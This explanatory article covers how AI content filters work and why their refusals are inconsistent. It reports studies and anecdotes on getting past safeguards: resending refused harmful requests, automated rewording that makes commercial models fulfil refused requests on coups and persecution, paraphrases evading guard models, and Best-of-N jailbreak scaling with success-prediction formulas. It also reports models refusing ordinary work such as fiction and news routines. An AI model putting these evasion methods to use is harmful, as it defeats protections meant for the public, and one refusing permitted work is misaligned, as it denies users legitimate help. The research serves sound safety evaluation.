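# Inconsistent AI content filters, repeated prompting after refusals, and whether moderation can be made deterministic

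## What is a content filter, and what would make it consistent?

A content filter is any part of an AI system that decides whether to block a request or an answer. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that compose text one small piece at a time. The companies behind these chatbots screen what goes into the model and what comes out. They also train the model to decline some requests, and that training counts as a content filter too. A *refusal* is any response that declines a request, whichever part of the system produced it.

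A user whose request is refused can sometimes get an answer by sending the same words again or rephrasing them. Whether anyone can prevent this depends on how the filters work and on what people mean by "consistent."

### The layers a request passes through

Commercial systems stack several filters. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes most of one such stack, and other providers' systems look broadly similar, though the order and details vary.

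Fixed rules are the simplest layer. Cloudera's *Content filters in Guardrails*, part of the manual for a business data platform, describes a blocked-words list in which an administrator enters a keyword and chooses whether capital letters matter and whether a match rejects the whole request or only replaces the matched text with asterisks. Search patterns can block many related strings instead of a single phrase. Anthropic also applies a fixed rule to uploaded images. It computes a hash of each one, a short digital fingerprint, and compares it with databases of known child sexual abuse material. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* lists both blocklists and trained filtering models among the default settings for the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts.

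Those trained models are classifiers, which sort text into categories without relying on a list of words for each one. An input classifier reads the request. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, each set up to detect one kind of violation, and several can run at once. When one flags a violation, the system can add instructions that steer the model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether. Sometimes a filter blocks the request before it reaches the main model. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) recorded a case in which Microsoft's Azure service blocked a prompt this way and returned an error.

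If the request reaches the model, the model may still refuse. Developers train this behaviour with examples and human feedback, which produce a tendency spread over billions of numerical weights, with no written rule that anyone could look up. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports such refusals from Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given the internet infrastructure company to find security flaws in Cloudflare's code. The model declined some of the work even though it lacked the additional safeguards of Anthropic's public models.

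An output classifier then checks the answer. OpenAI offers developers a moderation tool that scores a request and the generated reply separately. It warns them that an appropriate refusal can be flagged, since it may discuss the harmful content that was requested. Where a product displays text as the model generates it, the block can come after part of the answer has appeared. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* tells one group of business customers to expect errors in the middle of an answer.

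As well as filtering requests, providers can act against accounts based on patterns of requests. OpenAI says that, under a procedure it introduced with GPT-5, it classifies requests by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly reaches the high levels gets errors and a warning email. If the risky requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. An account's record can also affect the other layers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model itself refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company assesses as higher risk.

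A published refusal rate may therefore describe only part of the filtering a user encounters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, reports how often the model resists attempts to talk it out of refusing, and states that these tests cover the main model without the production classifiers.

### From a score to a decision

A classifier produces numbers. OpenAI's moderation tool returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, such as harassment or self-harm, and a higher score means higher confidence. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. If the scores are *calibrated*, they can be read as probabilities, so about 80% of the items that score 0.8 violate the policy. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced better-calibrated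 scores.

The filter blocks anything that scores at or above a threshold and passes anything below it. Instead of a fine scale, Microsoft uses four severity levels, from "safe" to "high", in each of four categories. Varshney (2025), answering a customer on Microsoft's support forum, explained that the default setting blocks content of medium severity or higher, that this sometimes blocks legitimate text, and that customers can change the threshold.

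The right threshold depends on which mistakes one prefers. Suppose a filter receives 1,000 requests, 100 of which it should block. With a threshold of 0.5, it blocks 80 of those 100 and 18 of the 900 harmless requests. Its *coverage*, the share of harmful requests it blocks, is 80%. Its rate of *over-blocking*, the share of harmless requests it blocks, is 2%. With a threshold of 0.3, the filter might block 95 of the harmful requests and 90 of the harmless ones, which gives 95% coverage and 10% over-blocking. Nearly half of the requests it blocks would then be harmless.

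Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) point out in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a guard can stop all forbidden content by blocking everything, or allow all permitted content by blocking nothing. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better classifier.

The model's own refusals have no threshold that an engineer could adjust in this way. A language model usually picks each next word partly at random from a list of candidates weighted by probability, and a refusal is one of the texts this process can produce.

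### Two kinds of inconsistency, and two things that resemble it

Cloudflare's engineers found that the same request to Mythos Preview could produce different outcomes on different runs. This *run-to-run inconsistency* can arise because the model chooses its words partly by chance, so one run may open with an apology and the next with an answer. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) documents such flips in smaller models when the random seed (the number that starts a computer's random draws) or the temperature (the setting for how much chance enters the choice of words) changes.

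They also found *wording inconsistency*, where requests that mean the same but are phrased differently get different decisions. In one case the model found and confirmed several serious memory bugs, then refused to write a program demonstrating them. It answered differently when the engineers framed the same request another way. This can happen without any randomness, because a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 can score one phrasing 0.52 and a paraphrase 0.48 on every run.

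In *When Safety Blocks Sense*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) define "semantic confusion" as a model accepting one prompt but rejecting another that is close to it in meaning. They measure closeness with a program that converts each prompt into a list of numbers and compares the lists. To look for such pairs, they built a collection of about 10,000 harmless prompts, arranged in clusters of paraphrases. The prompts need to be harmless because a single word can make one of two nearly identical requests dangerous, in which case a filter should treat them differently. If both are harmless, accepting one and rejecting the other is always a mistake.

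Anonto and colleagues criticize earlier tests for relying on the false rejection rate, which only averages over-blocking across unrelated prompts. Two filters could each reject 10% of harmless prompts, one by rejecting every version of a tenth of the questions, the other by rejecting a tenth of the versions of every question. Only the second filter gives a refused user much reason to rephrase. They also found cases in which stricter refusal did not increase inconsistency, so the two need to be measured separately.

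To a user, a filter that has changed over time can look much like one that varies from run to run. Mike Loukides, who compiles a monthly list of technology trends for O'Reilly, had for a couple of months run a daily Claude routine that picks out important articles from technology news sites. One day Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards blocked it. OpenAI tells developers that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation tool, and that rules based on the model's scores may need adjusting. A filter updated this way may give one answer all of Monday and another all of Tuesday, while staying consistent from run to run within each day.

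Context is the other source of confusion, because many filters consider more than the latest message and can treat the same request differently in different settings. Loukides's blocked session kept returning the same error whatever he typed, apparently because the safeguards judged the whole conversation, while a new session worked. In June 2026 OpenAI told users that many recent risky requests could temporarily trigger extra checks on everything an account sent, including messages about unrelated subjects. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an approved firm can get help with authorised break-in tests that the safeguards may block for other customers.

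### Deterministic, predictable, correct

A *deterministic filter* always returns the same decision for the same input, while the decision of a *stochastic filter* depends partly on chance. The input includes everything the filter reads, so a deterministic filter that reads account history may still return different decisions when two people submit the same sentence.

A *predictable filter* is one whose decisions an informed user could foresee from its published rules. A correct filter blocks what it should block and allows the rest. Coverage and over-blocking measure how close a filter comes to being correct. A filter can have one of these properties and lack another, though people tend to call them all "consistent".

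The sample entries for the blocked-words list in Cloudera's manual include the phrase "act as", set to reject any request that contains it, presumably because manipulative prompts often do. A filter with that entry would reject a question about whether aspirin can act as a blood thinner. The filter would be deterministic, because it would reject the question every time, and predictable to anyone who had read the list. It would still be wrong, because the rule is flawed even though it is enforced exactly. Amer and colleagues note that a program can exactly enforce a ban on a defined set of phrasings, but that exact enforcement does not establish that a policy captures what safety requires.

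Engineers can remove chance from a neural network by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next word. This makes it deterministic in principle, although the hardware and software running it can still cause variation in practice. Even without that variation, users couldn't work out its decision in advance from billions of weights.

Mittal tested whether the behaviour of four models, all now well behind the state of the art, matched their own stated policies. Each model stated its rules for 45 categories of harm, and Mittal compared these with its behaviour at temperature zero. Behaviour matched the stated rule in about 80% of the scored cases for OpenAI's o4-mini, 55% for GPT-4.1, 29% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 25% for Llama-3.3-70B. The score for o4-mini excludes 13 categories for which it declined to describe any policy. DeepSeek's model stated that it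 would always refuse requests for religious proselytising, then complied with all ten test requests, including one for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. The result shows that removing chance does not by itself make a model's behaviour predictable. Prediction may still be possible, because a rule the provider has written and published is a better guide than the model's own account.

Publishing a filter's rules helps users predict its decisions only when the rules alone determine the outcome. A University of Chicago study of moderation in generative AI products recommends that companies disclose their banned terms and explain how they reach decisions. That would be enough for a word list, but a user who knows that a classifier's threshold is 0.5 still has to guess the score.

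A filter can give correct verdicts without being deterministic or predictable. A stochastic classifier that blocks a disguised harmful request on 99 runs out of 100 is nearly always right about it, even if no outsider could have foreseen the block. A filter can be predictable without being deterministic only in a loose sense, because nobody can foresee the outcome of a random draw. But if a filter blocks a flagrant violation of its published rules 999 times in 1,000, an informed user knows well enough what to expect.

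### The two claims

Critics of erratic refusals often argue that inconsistency encourages people to revise refused prompts, since a second attempt sometimes works. Honest users have this incentive too, and providers encourage them to retry. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* advises people whose permitted request was blocked to try again with a narrower scope and only the necessary context, but cautions that new wording does not change whether a request is allowed. Loukides edited the description that had apparently triggered the safeguards, and the routine ran in a new session. Repeated attempts like these can also help people find gaps in a filter's coverage.

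The second claim is that deterministic moderation would stop users from refining their prompts after a refusal. It would by definition block a *resend*, which repeats a refused request unchanged, as long as nothing else the filter reads has changed. A *rewording* keeps the aim but changes the text, which makes it a new input. Determinism guarantees only that identical inputs get the same decision, so a reworded request may still pass.

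## How often does the same request get different answers?

Measuring run-to-run inconsistency requires sending the same text many times while holding everything else fixed. This is easiest with small models that anyone can download and run, so the most detailed figures come from them. The evidence on commercial systems is more limited, and some of it was found by accident.

### Twenty runs of the same request

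In *The Instability of Safety*, last revised in October 2026, Erik Larsen tested four open models: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 3 12B, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B. All four are small by current standards, with 7 to 12 billion weights. Larsen sent each model 876 harmful requests from two standard test collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each request was sent 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures, from 0 to 1, and five random seeds. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged whether each of the 70,080 responses refused, partly complied or fully complied.

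Larsen's stability index is the share of a request's responses that fall into the most common of those three categories:

stability index = responses in the most common category ÷ 20

If a model refuses a request 12 times, partly complies 5 times and fully complies 3 times, the index is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6. A request that gets the same label every time scores 1. Larsen calls a request unstable if it scores below 0.8, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 responses have the same label.

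The study's headline figure is the flip rate, a looser measure that gives the share of requests that received at least two different labels in 20 runs. Gemma flipped on 18.4% of requests, Qwen 2.5 on 26.3%, Llama on 27.3% and Qwen 3 on 27.7%. Far fewer requests were unstable, between 6.7% and 12.0% depending on the model. So when a model flipped on a request, it usually still made the same decision in at least 16 of the 20 runs.

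Higher temperatures made flips more common. Comparing five runs at the same temperature, Larsen found that an average of 7.8% of requests flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. The rise was steepest for Llama, from 5.1% to 23.6%. Even at temperature 0, the text of the replies varied. Llama produced exactly the same reply on all five runs for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 for only 17.6%. Larsen attributes this to tiny rounding differences in the graphics chips, which process many requests in a batch.

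Testing a request only once can therefore mislead. For Llama, one response drawn at random matched the majority of all 20 runs 92.5% of the time, so a benchmark that tests each request once would misjudge about one request in 13. With three responses, agreement rose to 95.1%. Among only the five runs at temperature 0, a single response matched the majority 98.7% of the time.

### How much of this comes from the measurement

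Some of the flips come from the judge. At temperature 0, Larsen found nine requests for which the judge gave different labels to five identical replies from Qwen 2.5. These account for a ninth of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at that temperature. The true share is probably higher, because this check works only when all five replies are identical. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with the first on 89.1% of responses from the two models whose replies both judges labelled. When Larsen kept only the responses on which the judges agreed, the flip rate for those models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This may also have removed real variation, since judges tend to disagree on borderline replies.

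How partial answers are counted makes a bigger difference. With three categories, a model counts as flipping if it refuses flatly on one run and on the next withholds the main content but adds some general information. Few users would call that a change of decision. Counting partial answers as refusals cuts the average flip rate from 24.9% to 11.4%, and counting them as compliance cuts it to 17.8%. For someone who resends a request hoping for a full answer, the relevant figure is 11.4%, the share of harmful requests that these models answered in full on some runs and not on others.

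Larsen also looked at how many tries such a person would need. Of the 3,504 pairings of a request with a model, 454 produced at least one full answer. For those 454, the median expected number of tries before the first full answer was two. About 55 pairings in which the model complied on every run pull that median down.

None of the four models had a separate classifier screening its inputs or outputs, and Larsen cautions that larger models may behave differently.

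### Commercial models

The nearest equivalent for commercial models is Jordan's (2026) *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, a study mainly about a persuasion technique. In August 2026, Jordan sent 7,664 prompts to six models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at the providers' default settings. Jordan then excluded the plainly harmful prompts, leaving those that were controversial or that looked dangerous but were harmless, and sent each refused one four more times, each time in a new conversation. Two other models judged the replies, and a reply counted only if they agreed on it.

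Depending on the model, between 1.9% and 15.0% of the refused prompts got mixed answers on the four retries. Across all six models, 400 of about 4,500 did, or 9%. These shares depend heavily on how one counts replies the judges dispute.

Four retries also miss some inconsistency. A request with a 5% chance of passing will fail all four times in 81% of cases and look like a firm refusal. Jordan's definition also did not count a prompt as mixed if the model refused it at first and then answered it on all four retries, although the user would have seen the decision change.

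Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives chance more room to affect the decision. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) collected up to 25 outputs per prompt from four such models and found that decisions varied much less when the reasoning was held fixed and only the answer was regenerated. A model may happen to start reasoning about a request's dangers in one run and refuse, then reason differently in another run and comply.

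### Filters that changed their decision

Separate filters can be erratic too. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, Potash (2026) had six commercial models play a game in which the model reads up to 1,024 opening paragraphs from Wikipedia and must identify a secretly chosen one by asking yes/no questions. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the model Kimi K3, rejected the largest sets as "high risk". Potash traced the rejections to three paragraphs by repeatedly halving the set. The paragraphs were about a class of Taiwanese frigates, a purged Chinese intellectual and a Hong Kong activist whom the Chinese authorities had detained.

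During this search, Potash sent the same request ten times in a row, and Moonshot's filter blocked it every time, although two earlier requests with the same prompt had passed. Potash therefore began accepting a block after one result but a pass only after three in a row.

Moonshot's filter seems more likely to have kept the same decision for a stretch and then changed it than to have decided each request at random. Of the eight games with all 1,024 paragraphs, Moonshot refused seven and let one run to the end, and a complete game sends the whole set eleven times. If each request had an independent one-in-six chance of passing, to match the two passes in twelve, eleven passes in a row would happen less than once in 300 million games. The decision may have changed because a different server or version was handling the traffic, but Potash does not give a cause. If the decision did hold for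 a stretch, resending the request immediately would have been useless, but trying again later might have worked. Z.ai, another Chinese provider, rejected every request of that size.

In *Naïve Exposure of Generative AI Capabilities Undermines Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked commercial chatbots to make pictures of faces look more natural. Occasionally a chatbot started on the picture and then refused to deliver it, and repeating the request unchanged sometimes worked. This happened in under 5% of their observations, too few for them to calculate a success rate. They could not see inside the systems, but suggest the cause could be randomness in the image generator, in the filter that checks its output, or in both. If the cause is the generator, the filter may well be deterministic, because each attempt gives it a slightly different picture to check.

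In Android Authority's *I used to love Claude* (2026), a journalist describes planning a short story with Claude Sonnet 5 in which aliens deliver lost writings that cast doubt on religious claims. Claude refused, even after the journalist explained that this was fiction. When the journalist went through the same prompts in a new conversation, Claude worked on the scenario without complaint. This is a single anecdote from July 2026, and it can't isolate the effect of chance beyond the first message, because each later reply also depends on the model's earlier replies.

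Those earlier replies can greatly affect how often a model answers. In another part of the study, Jordan asked nine models 60 questions, such as which institution of a certain kind most deserved some criticism. After refusing an unrelated request, five models answered significantly less often, by 12 to 31 percentage points, while Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 answered more often. The answer rate for Sonnet 5, the journalist's model, fell from 20.0% to 13.5%, which was not statistically significant. Even when the models had first answered a harmless factual question, the answer rate fell by 18 points on average.

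### The same meaning in other words

The most direct tests of whether rewording changes a filter's decision have been on guard models, the separate classifiers that developers add to a chatbot. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) examined six that are free to download, two sizes each of Meta's Llama Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma. They paraphrased the chatbot's answers but not the user's requests, so the study tests output filtering. They counted answers scoring above 0.5 as safe. One guard model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98, but gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", a score of 0.41.

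Pinneri and Louizos counted how often at least one paraphrase of an answer got a different label from the original. This happened in under 1% of cases for every guard model when the original answer scored 0.75 or more, and in 24% to 83% of cases when it scored in the ambiguous range from 0.25 to 0.75.

The result is more surprising for answers scoring 0.25 or less, which the guard models rated clearly unsafe. A paraphrase changed the label in 36% to 75% of these cases. If that held generally, rewording would often get clearly harmful text past a guard model, but there are two reasons to doubt the result. First, several of the percentages are round numbers such as 50, 60 and 75, which suggests that few answers fell into this group. Second, a small language model both wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning, and in a separate test, slightly under a tenth of the pairs it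 accepted as equivalent were not. Some of the label changes may therefore have been correct, since a paraphrase that softens a hateful sentence should get a better score.

They also trained the guard models to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score. Training towards the group's average score produced some of the lowest flip rates, but it also pushed scores upwards, so the guard models labelled more answers safe and became less accurate. A more cautious target cut average flip rates by 45% to 81% and raised accuracy for five of the six models. The gains were more uneven on styles that the training had not included, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. For Llama Guard and Granite Guardian, labels for clearly safe answers changed more often after the training than before.

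Rewording a request tests the whole system, including the model's own refusals. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested models with 144 requests for help with authoritarian politics, on subjects such as election manipulation and press censorship. An automated search reworded each refused request up to 64 times while keeping its aim. For each of the study's eight commercial models, the table gives the share of initially refused requests that the model fulfilled after rewording.

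| Model | English | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 91% | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64% | 60% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8% | 32% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% | 38% | 35% |
| Doubao | 69% | 83% | 87% |
| DeepSeek | 88% | 58% | 27% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 68% | 39% | 51% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 74% | 84% | 77% |

The models differed widely, and a high initial refusal rate did not predict a low figure here. No language was the weakest for every model. Claude Opus 4.7 kept refusing most consistently in English, while DeepSeek did far worse in English than in the other two languages.

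These rates are for a program that could reword a request up to 64 times, so they overstate what a person would achieve by rephrasing once or twice. If the tries were independent, a filter that stopped 98% of rewordings would still let about 73% of requests through within 64 tries, which is roughly the average for the four Chinese models in English. Liu and colleagues call their results preliminary and describe them as a stress test.

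A second experiment in the same study shows the effect of translation on lawful requests from ordinary citizens, such as requests for help organising a petition. In English, the Chinese companies' models refused about 62 percentage points more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign democracy. The country is part of what the request means, so that gap is not an inconsistency over wording. But when the same requests were in Chinese, the gap shrank to under 20 points. Some of the missing refusals had become evasive or heavily qualified replies, and counting those as refusals raises the gap to 32 points. Even so, whether the models helped with a petition about China depended on the language of the request.

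### Which requests are unstable

Some kinds of request are much more unstable than others. Larsen sorted the 876 prompts into categories by keyword. Of the 112 requests for copyrighted material, 89.3% were unstable, and the models fully complied with such requests 45.9% of the time. By comparison, 22% of hacking requests, 20% of misinformation requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests were unstable. Larsen explains that models get clear guidance on self-harm in training, whereas it is debatable whether reproducing a song or a page of a novel does any harm. Requests containing openly dangerous words, such as "bomb", were slightly more stable than the rest.

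Larsen also reports that the more often a model complied with a request, the less stable its decisions were. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models refused most requests nearly every time. That gives a stability score close to 1, so almost any compliance lowers it.

Small changes in wording show a similar pattern. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models, on slightly altered versions of prompts they had refused. For some kinds of text, such as the ransom note that ransomware displays, more than 20% of the refusals flipped. Neither model ever complied with a request for working malware. A ransom note is a short piece of threatening prose that a novelist might also want, while a stranger asking a chatbot for working malware has few innocent uses for it.

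Most of the refused prompts that got mixed answers asked for something a person could use directly, such as instructions, code or a message to send. Jordan turned 265 of them into requests for an explanation of the same topic, and the models answered 263 of these on all four tries. The new versions ask for less than the originals did, so they don't count as rewordings in the sense used here. But they show that the same models, on the same topics, can be almost perfectly consistent when a request is well within what they allow.

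The people who gain most from resending a refused request are therefore those whose requests were close to the line. Many of them have a legitimate purpose, like the journalist with the story about aliens or someone who wants the words of a song. Others don't, since a ransom note can serve a real extortionist as well as a novelist. A person who asks outright for working malware will mostly get the same refusal again. Persistent rewording, however, can also work on requests that are hardly borderline. The requests that Liu and colleagues used included ethnic persecution and military coups, and with 64 tries their program got six of the eight commercial models to fulfil more than 60% of the requests they had refused in English.

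## Why does a filter that sometimes says yes reward another try?

Another try is worthwhile when the likely gain outweighs the effort. On most chatbots, resending a request takes a few seconds, so it can be worthwhile even when the *pass probability*, p, is small. This is the chance that a given request gets through on one attempt.

### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose that attempts are independent and p stays the same. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. In every other case at least one gets through, so

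success within N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request with a 1% chance of passing on each attempt. The request has about a 60% chance of getting through at least once in 90 attempts, although the ninetieth attempt is no more likely to work than the first.

If each attempt passes with probability p, a user who keeps trying until the request passes needs 1/p attempts on average. To see why, call that average E. The user always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it fails, leaving an average of E more to make. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. The average is five attempts if p is 20% and 50 if p is 2%.

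Let V be the value of the answer, c the time and effort an attempt takes, and p the chance that an attempt succeeds. One more attempt gains pV on average, so it is worthwhile when pV > c. If an answer would save someone 20 minutes and a resend takes ten seconds, resending is worthwhile when p is above 10/1,200, or about 0.8%. A rewording that takes a minute needs a p above 5%. If p really is fixed and known, earlier failures don't change the calculation, so someone for whom the first resend was worthwhile should, with the same numbers, also make the hundredth, unless the provider raises c, for example by limiting attempts.

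Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests once each to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, and none got through. They then sent each request 100 times, unchanged. A crude judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted at least one success for all 50 requests, but some of the answers it accepted were incoherent. A stricter judge, itself a language model, counted successes for half of the requests, and the researchers' informal reading found them for about 42%. If every request had the same chance of getting through on each try, a chance of 0.7% would be enough to produce the stricter judge's result. At that rate, a test that sends each of the 50 requests once would have none get through about 70% of the time.

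Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge mislabels one refusal in 200 as a success, it will report success for 39% of requests after 100 attempts each, even if the model refuses every time.

If a filter keeps the same decision for a while, as Moonshot's seems to have done, ten quick resends count as only one attempt, and the formula overstates the value of resending. For rewordings, p can be the share of phrasings that pass, so the formula can apply even to a deterministic filter. But people learn from refusals and adjust their wording, so their attempts are no longer independent draws with a fixed p. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) excludes adaptive prompting from its model for this reason.

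### What a refusal tells the user

Users rarely know p. Each refusal gives them some evidence about it, and how much depends on what they believe about the filter.

If a user knows that the filter is deterministic, they know after one refusal that it will refuse the exact same request every time, so they have no reason to resend it.

Now take a user who believes the filter is stochastic but has no idea how strict it is, and treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. Before the first attempt, the expected pass probability is 1/2. A refusal makes high values of p less believable, because a request with a high p would probably have passed. After k refusals, the weight on each value of p is proportional to (1 − p)^k. Taking both integrals from 0 to 1, the new average is

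expected pass probability = ∫ p(1 − p)^k dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 2)

This comes to 1/3 after one refusal, 1/12 after ten and 1/100 after 98. It keeps falling but never reaches zero. The user whose resends take ten seconds, and who needs a p of at least 1 in 120, would keep trying until the 118th refusal. By then the resends would have taken almost all of the 20 minutes the answer was supposed to save.

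Few people are that hopeful or that patient, and most don't know which kind of filter they face. Suppose a user thinks the filter is equally likely to be deterministic or stochastic. If it is deterministic, the user considers it equally likely to allow or refuse the request. If it is stochastic, the user has a uniform prior on p. After k refusals, the chance that a resend passes is 2/((k + 2)(k + 3)), which is 1/6 after the first refusal. This user should give up after 13 refusals instead of 118.

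A user who merely suspects that a filter is deterministic therefore loses most of the reason to resend. But this effect depends on what users believe. If a provider made its filter deterministic without telling anyone, users who had seen chatbots reverse their refusals would still have good reason to keep resending for a while.

### The same 2%, spread three ways

Studies of inconsistency usually report an average over many requests. Suppose that harmful requests get past a filter 2% of the time on average. The pass probabilities of individual requests could be spread in very different ways:

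- Every request has a p of 0.02.
- The values of p follow a Beta(1, 49) distribution. Beta distributions are a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and an average of α/(α + β). In this one, about 63% of requests have a p below 2%, and 8% have a p above 5%.
- One request in ten has a p of 0.2, and the rest have a p of 0.

The table gives the share of requests that get through within a given number of attempts. The last column shows when the user with the ten-second resend should give up, if that user knows the spread of p but not its value for the particular request.

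| Spread | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 500 attempts | Give up after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 2% | 18.3% | 63.6% | over 99.9% | never |
| Beta(1, 49) | 2% | 16.9% | 50.5% | 91.1% | 70 refusals |
| One in ten | 2% | 8.9% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 5 refusals |

The first row is 1 − 0.98^N. The second is N/(N + 49), which comes from averaging over the Beta distribution. In the third, nearly all of the passable requests get through within 50 attempts, and the other requests never do.

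These filters look the same in a test that sends each request once, but after 50 attempts one has let through more than six times as many requests as another. An average flip rate therefore doesn't show how much a persistent user can get through. To measure that, testers have to send each request many times and report the distribution of results.

Larsen's 20-run tests of small models suggest that success rates in practice differ greatly between requests, since most requests never got a full answer and a few got one every time. In the extreme case, a deterministic filter with the same 2% average would let 2% of requests through on every attempt and always block the rest, so resending would never raise the total above 2%.

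### Why the average slows down

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2025; first released in December 2024) showed that the success rate against the leading models of the time kept rising as the number of attempts, N, grew into the thousands. The share of requests that still failed roughly followed a power law, shrinking in proportion to N^(−b) for some constant b. If b is 1, doubling the number of attempts halves the failures.

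The power law is puzzling because the chance of failure on any single request should fall exponentially. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, every 34 further attempts halve the chance that every attempt so far has failed. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked this against data from Hughes and colleagues and found that the chance of failure did fall exponentially for each request, even for the models whose average followed a power law.

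The explanation lies in which requests are left over. Easy ones get through early, so those that remain are increasingly hard. After N attempts, most of the requests still failing have a p below roughly 1/N, and the speed of further progress depends on how many requests have such tiny pass probabilities. Suppose that the density of requests near p = 0 is about C·p^(b − 1), where C is a constant. When p is small, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−pN), so the average failure rate is approximately

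∫ C·p^(b − 1)·e^(−pN) dp = C·Γ(b)·N^(−b)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. Averaging these many exponential curves, each falling at its own rate, gives a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law only if the density has this form near zero.

The Beta(1, 49) spread behaves this way. Its failure rate is 49/(N + 49), which is 8.9% after 500 attempts and 4.7% after 1,000. The equal spread has no requests near zero, and its failure rate approaches zero much sooner. The third spread's failure rate stays at 90% however many attempts are made.

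Llama 3 8B was the one model in the data whose average success rate for harmful requests rose faster than a power law. Every request got through within the allotted attempts, so there were none that kept failing and slowed the rise.

Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws appear partly because of how researchers choose their material. Benchmark designers pick problems with a range of difficulty, and researchers study striking patterns more. Requests to a real chatbot may have a different mix of difficulty, so a value of b measured on a benchmark may not apply to them.

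### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Sending every request a thousand times is expensive, so researchers would rather estimate the spread of p from fewer attempts and extrapolate. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a method that does this by assuming that the values of p follow a Beta distribution.

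The density of that distribution is p^(α − 1)(1 − p)^(β − 1)/B(α, β), where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. To get the average failure rate, one multiplies the density by (1 − p)^N and integrates over p. The new factor merges with the (1 − p)^(β − 1) already there, which leaves another integral of the same form:

average failure = B(α, β + N)/B(α, β) = [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · [Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N)]

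As N grows, the second bracket approaches N^(−α). That gives the SABER formula:

success within N attempts ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

The parameter α plays the part of b, and the larger it is, the faster the remaining failures shrink.

The approximation can be very inaccurate when N is small compared with β. For the Beta(1, 49) spread it reduces to 1 − 49/N, which gives 2% for 50 attempts instead of the correct 50.5%. At 1,000 attempts it is nearly right, giving 95.1% instead of 95.3%. For smaller numbers of attempts, Feng and colleagues correct the approximation by replacing N with N + β + (α − 1)/2, which gives exactly the right value in this example.

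To use the method, a tester sends each request n times, counts the successes and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The version that Feng and colleagues mainly use then starts from the success rate observed at n attempts:

predicted success within N = 1 − (1 − success within n) · (n/N)^α

If 60% of requests get through within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 84%.

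The researchers tested SABER on 159 harmful requests in 12 settings, each a combination of one of three automated attack methods, one of two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and one of two judges. They made 10,000 attempts at each request in each setting to measure the true success rates. When SABER used 100 of those attempts per request to predict the success rate for 1,000 attempts, its predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points.

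A simpler method, which uses each request's observed success rate as its p in 1 − (1 − p)^N, was off by 12.04 points. Its flaw is that a request with no successes in 100 attempts gets a p of zero. A request whose true p is 0.5% will fail all 100 attempts 61% of the time, but it is almost certain to succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

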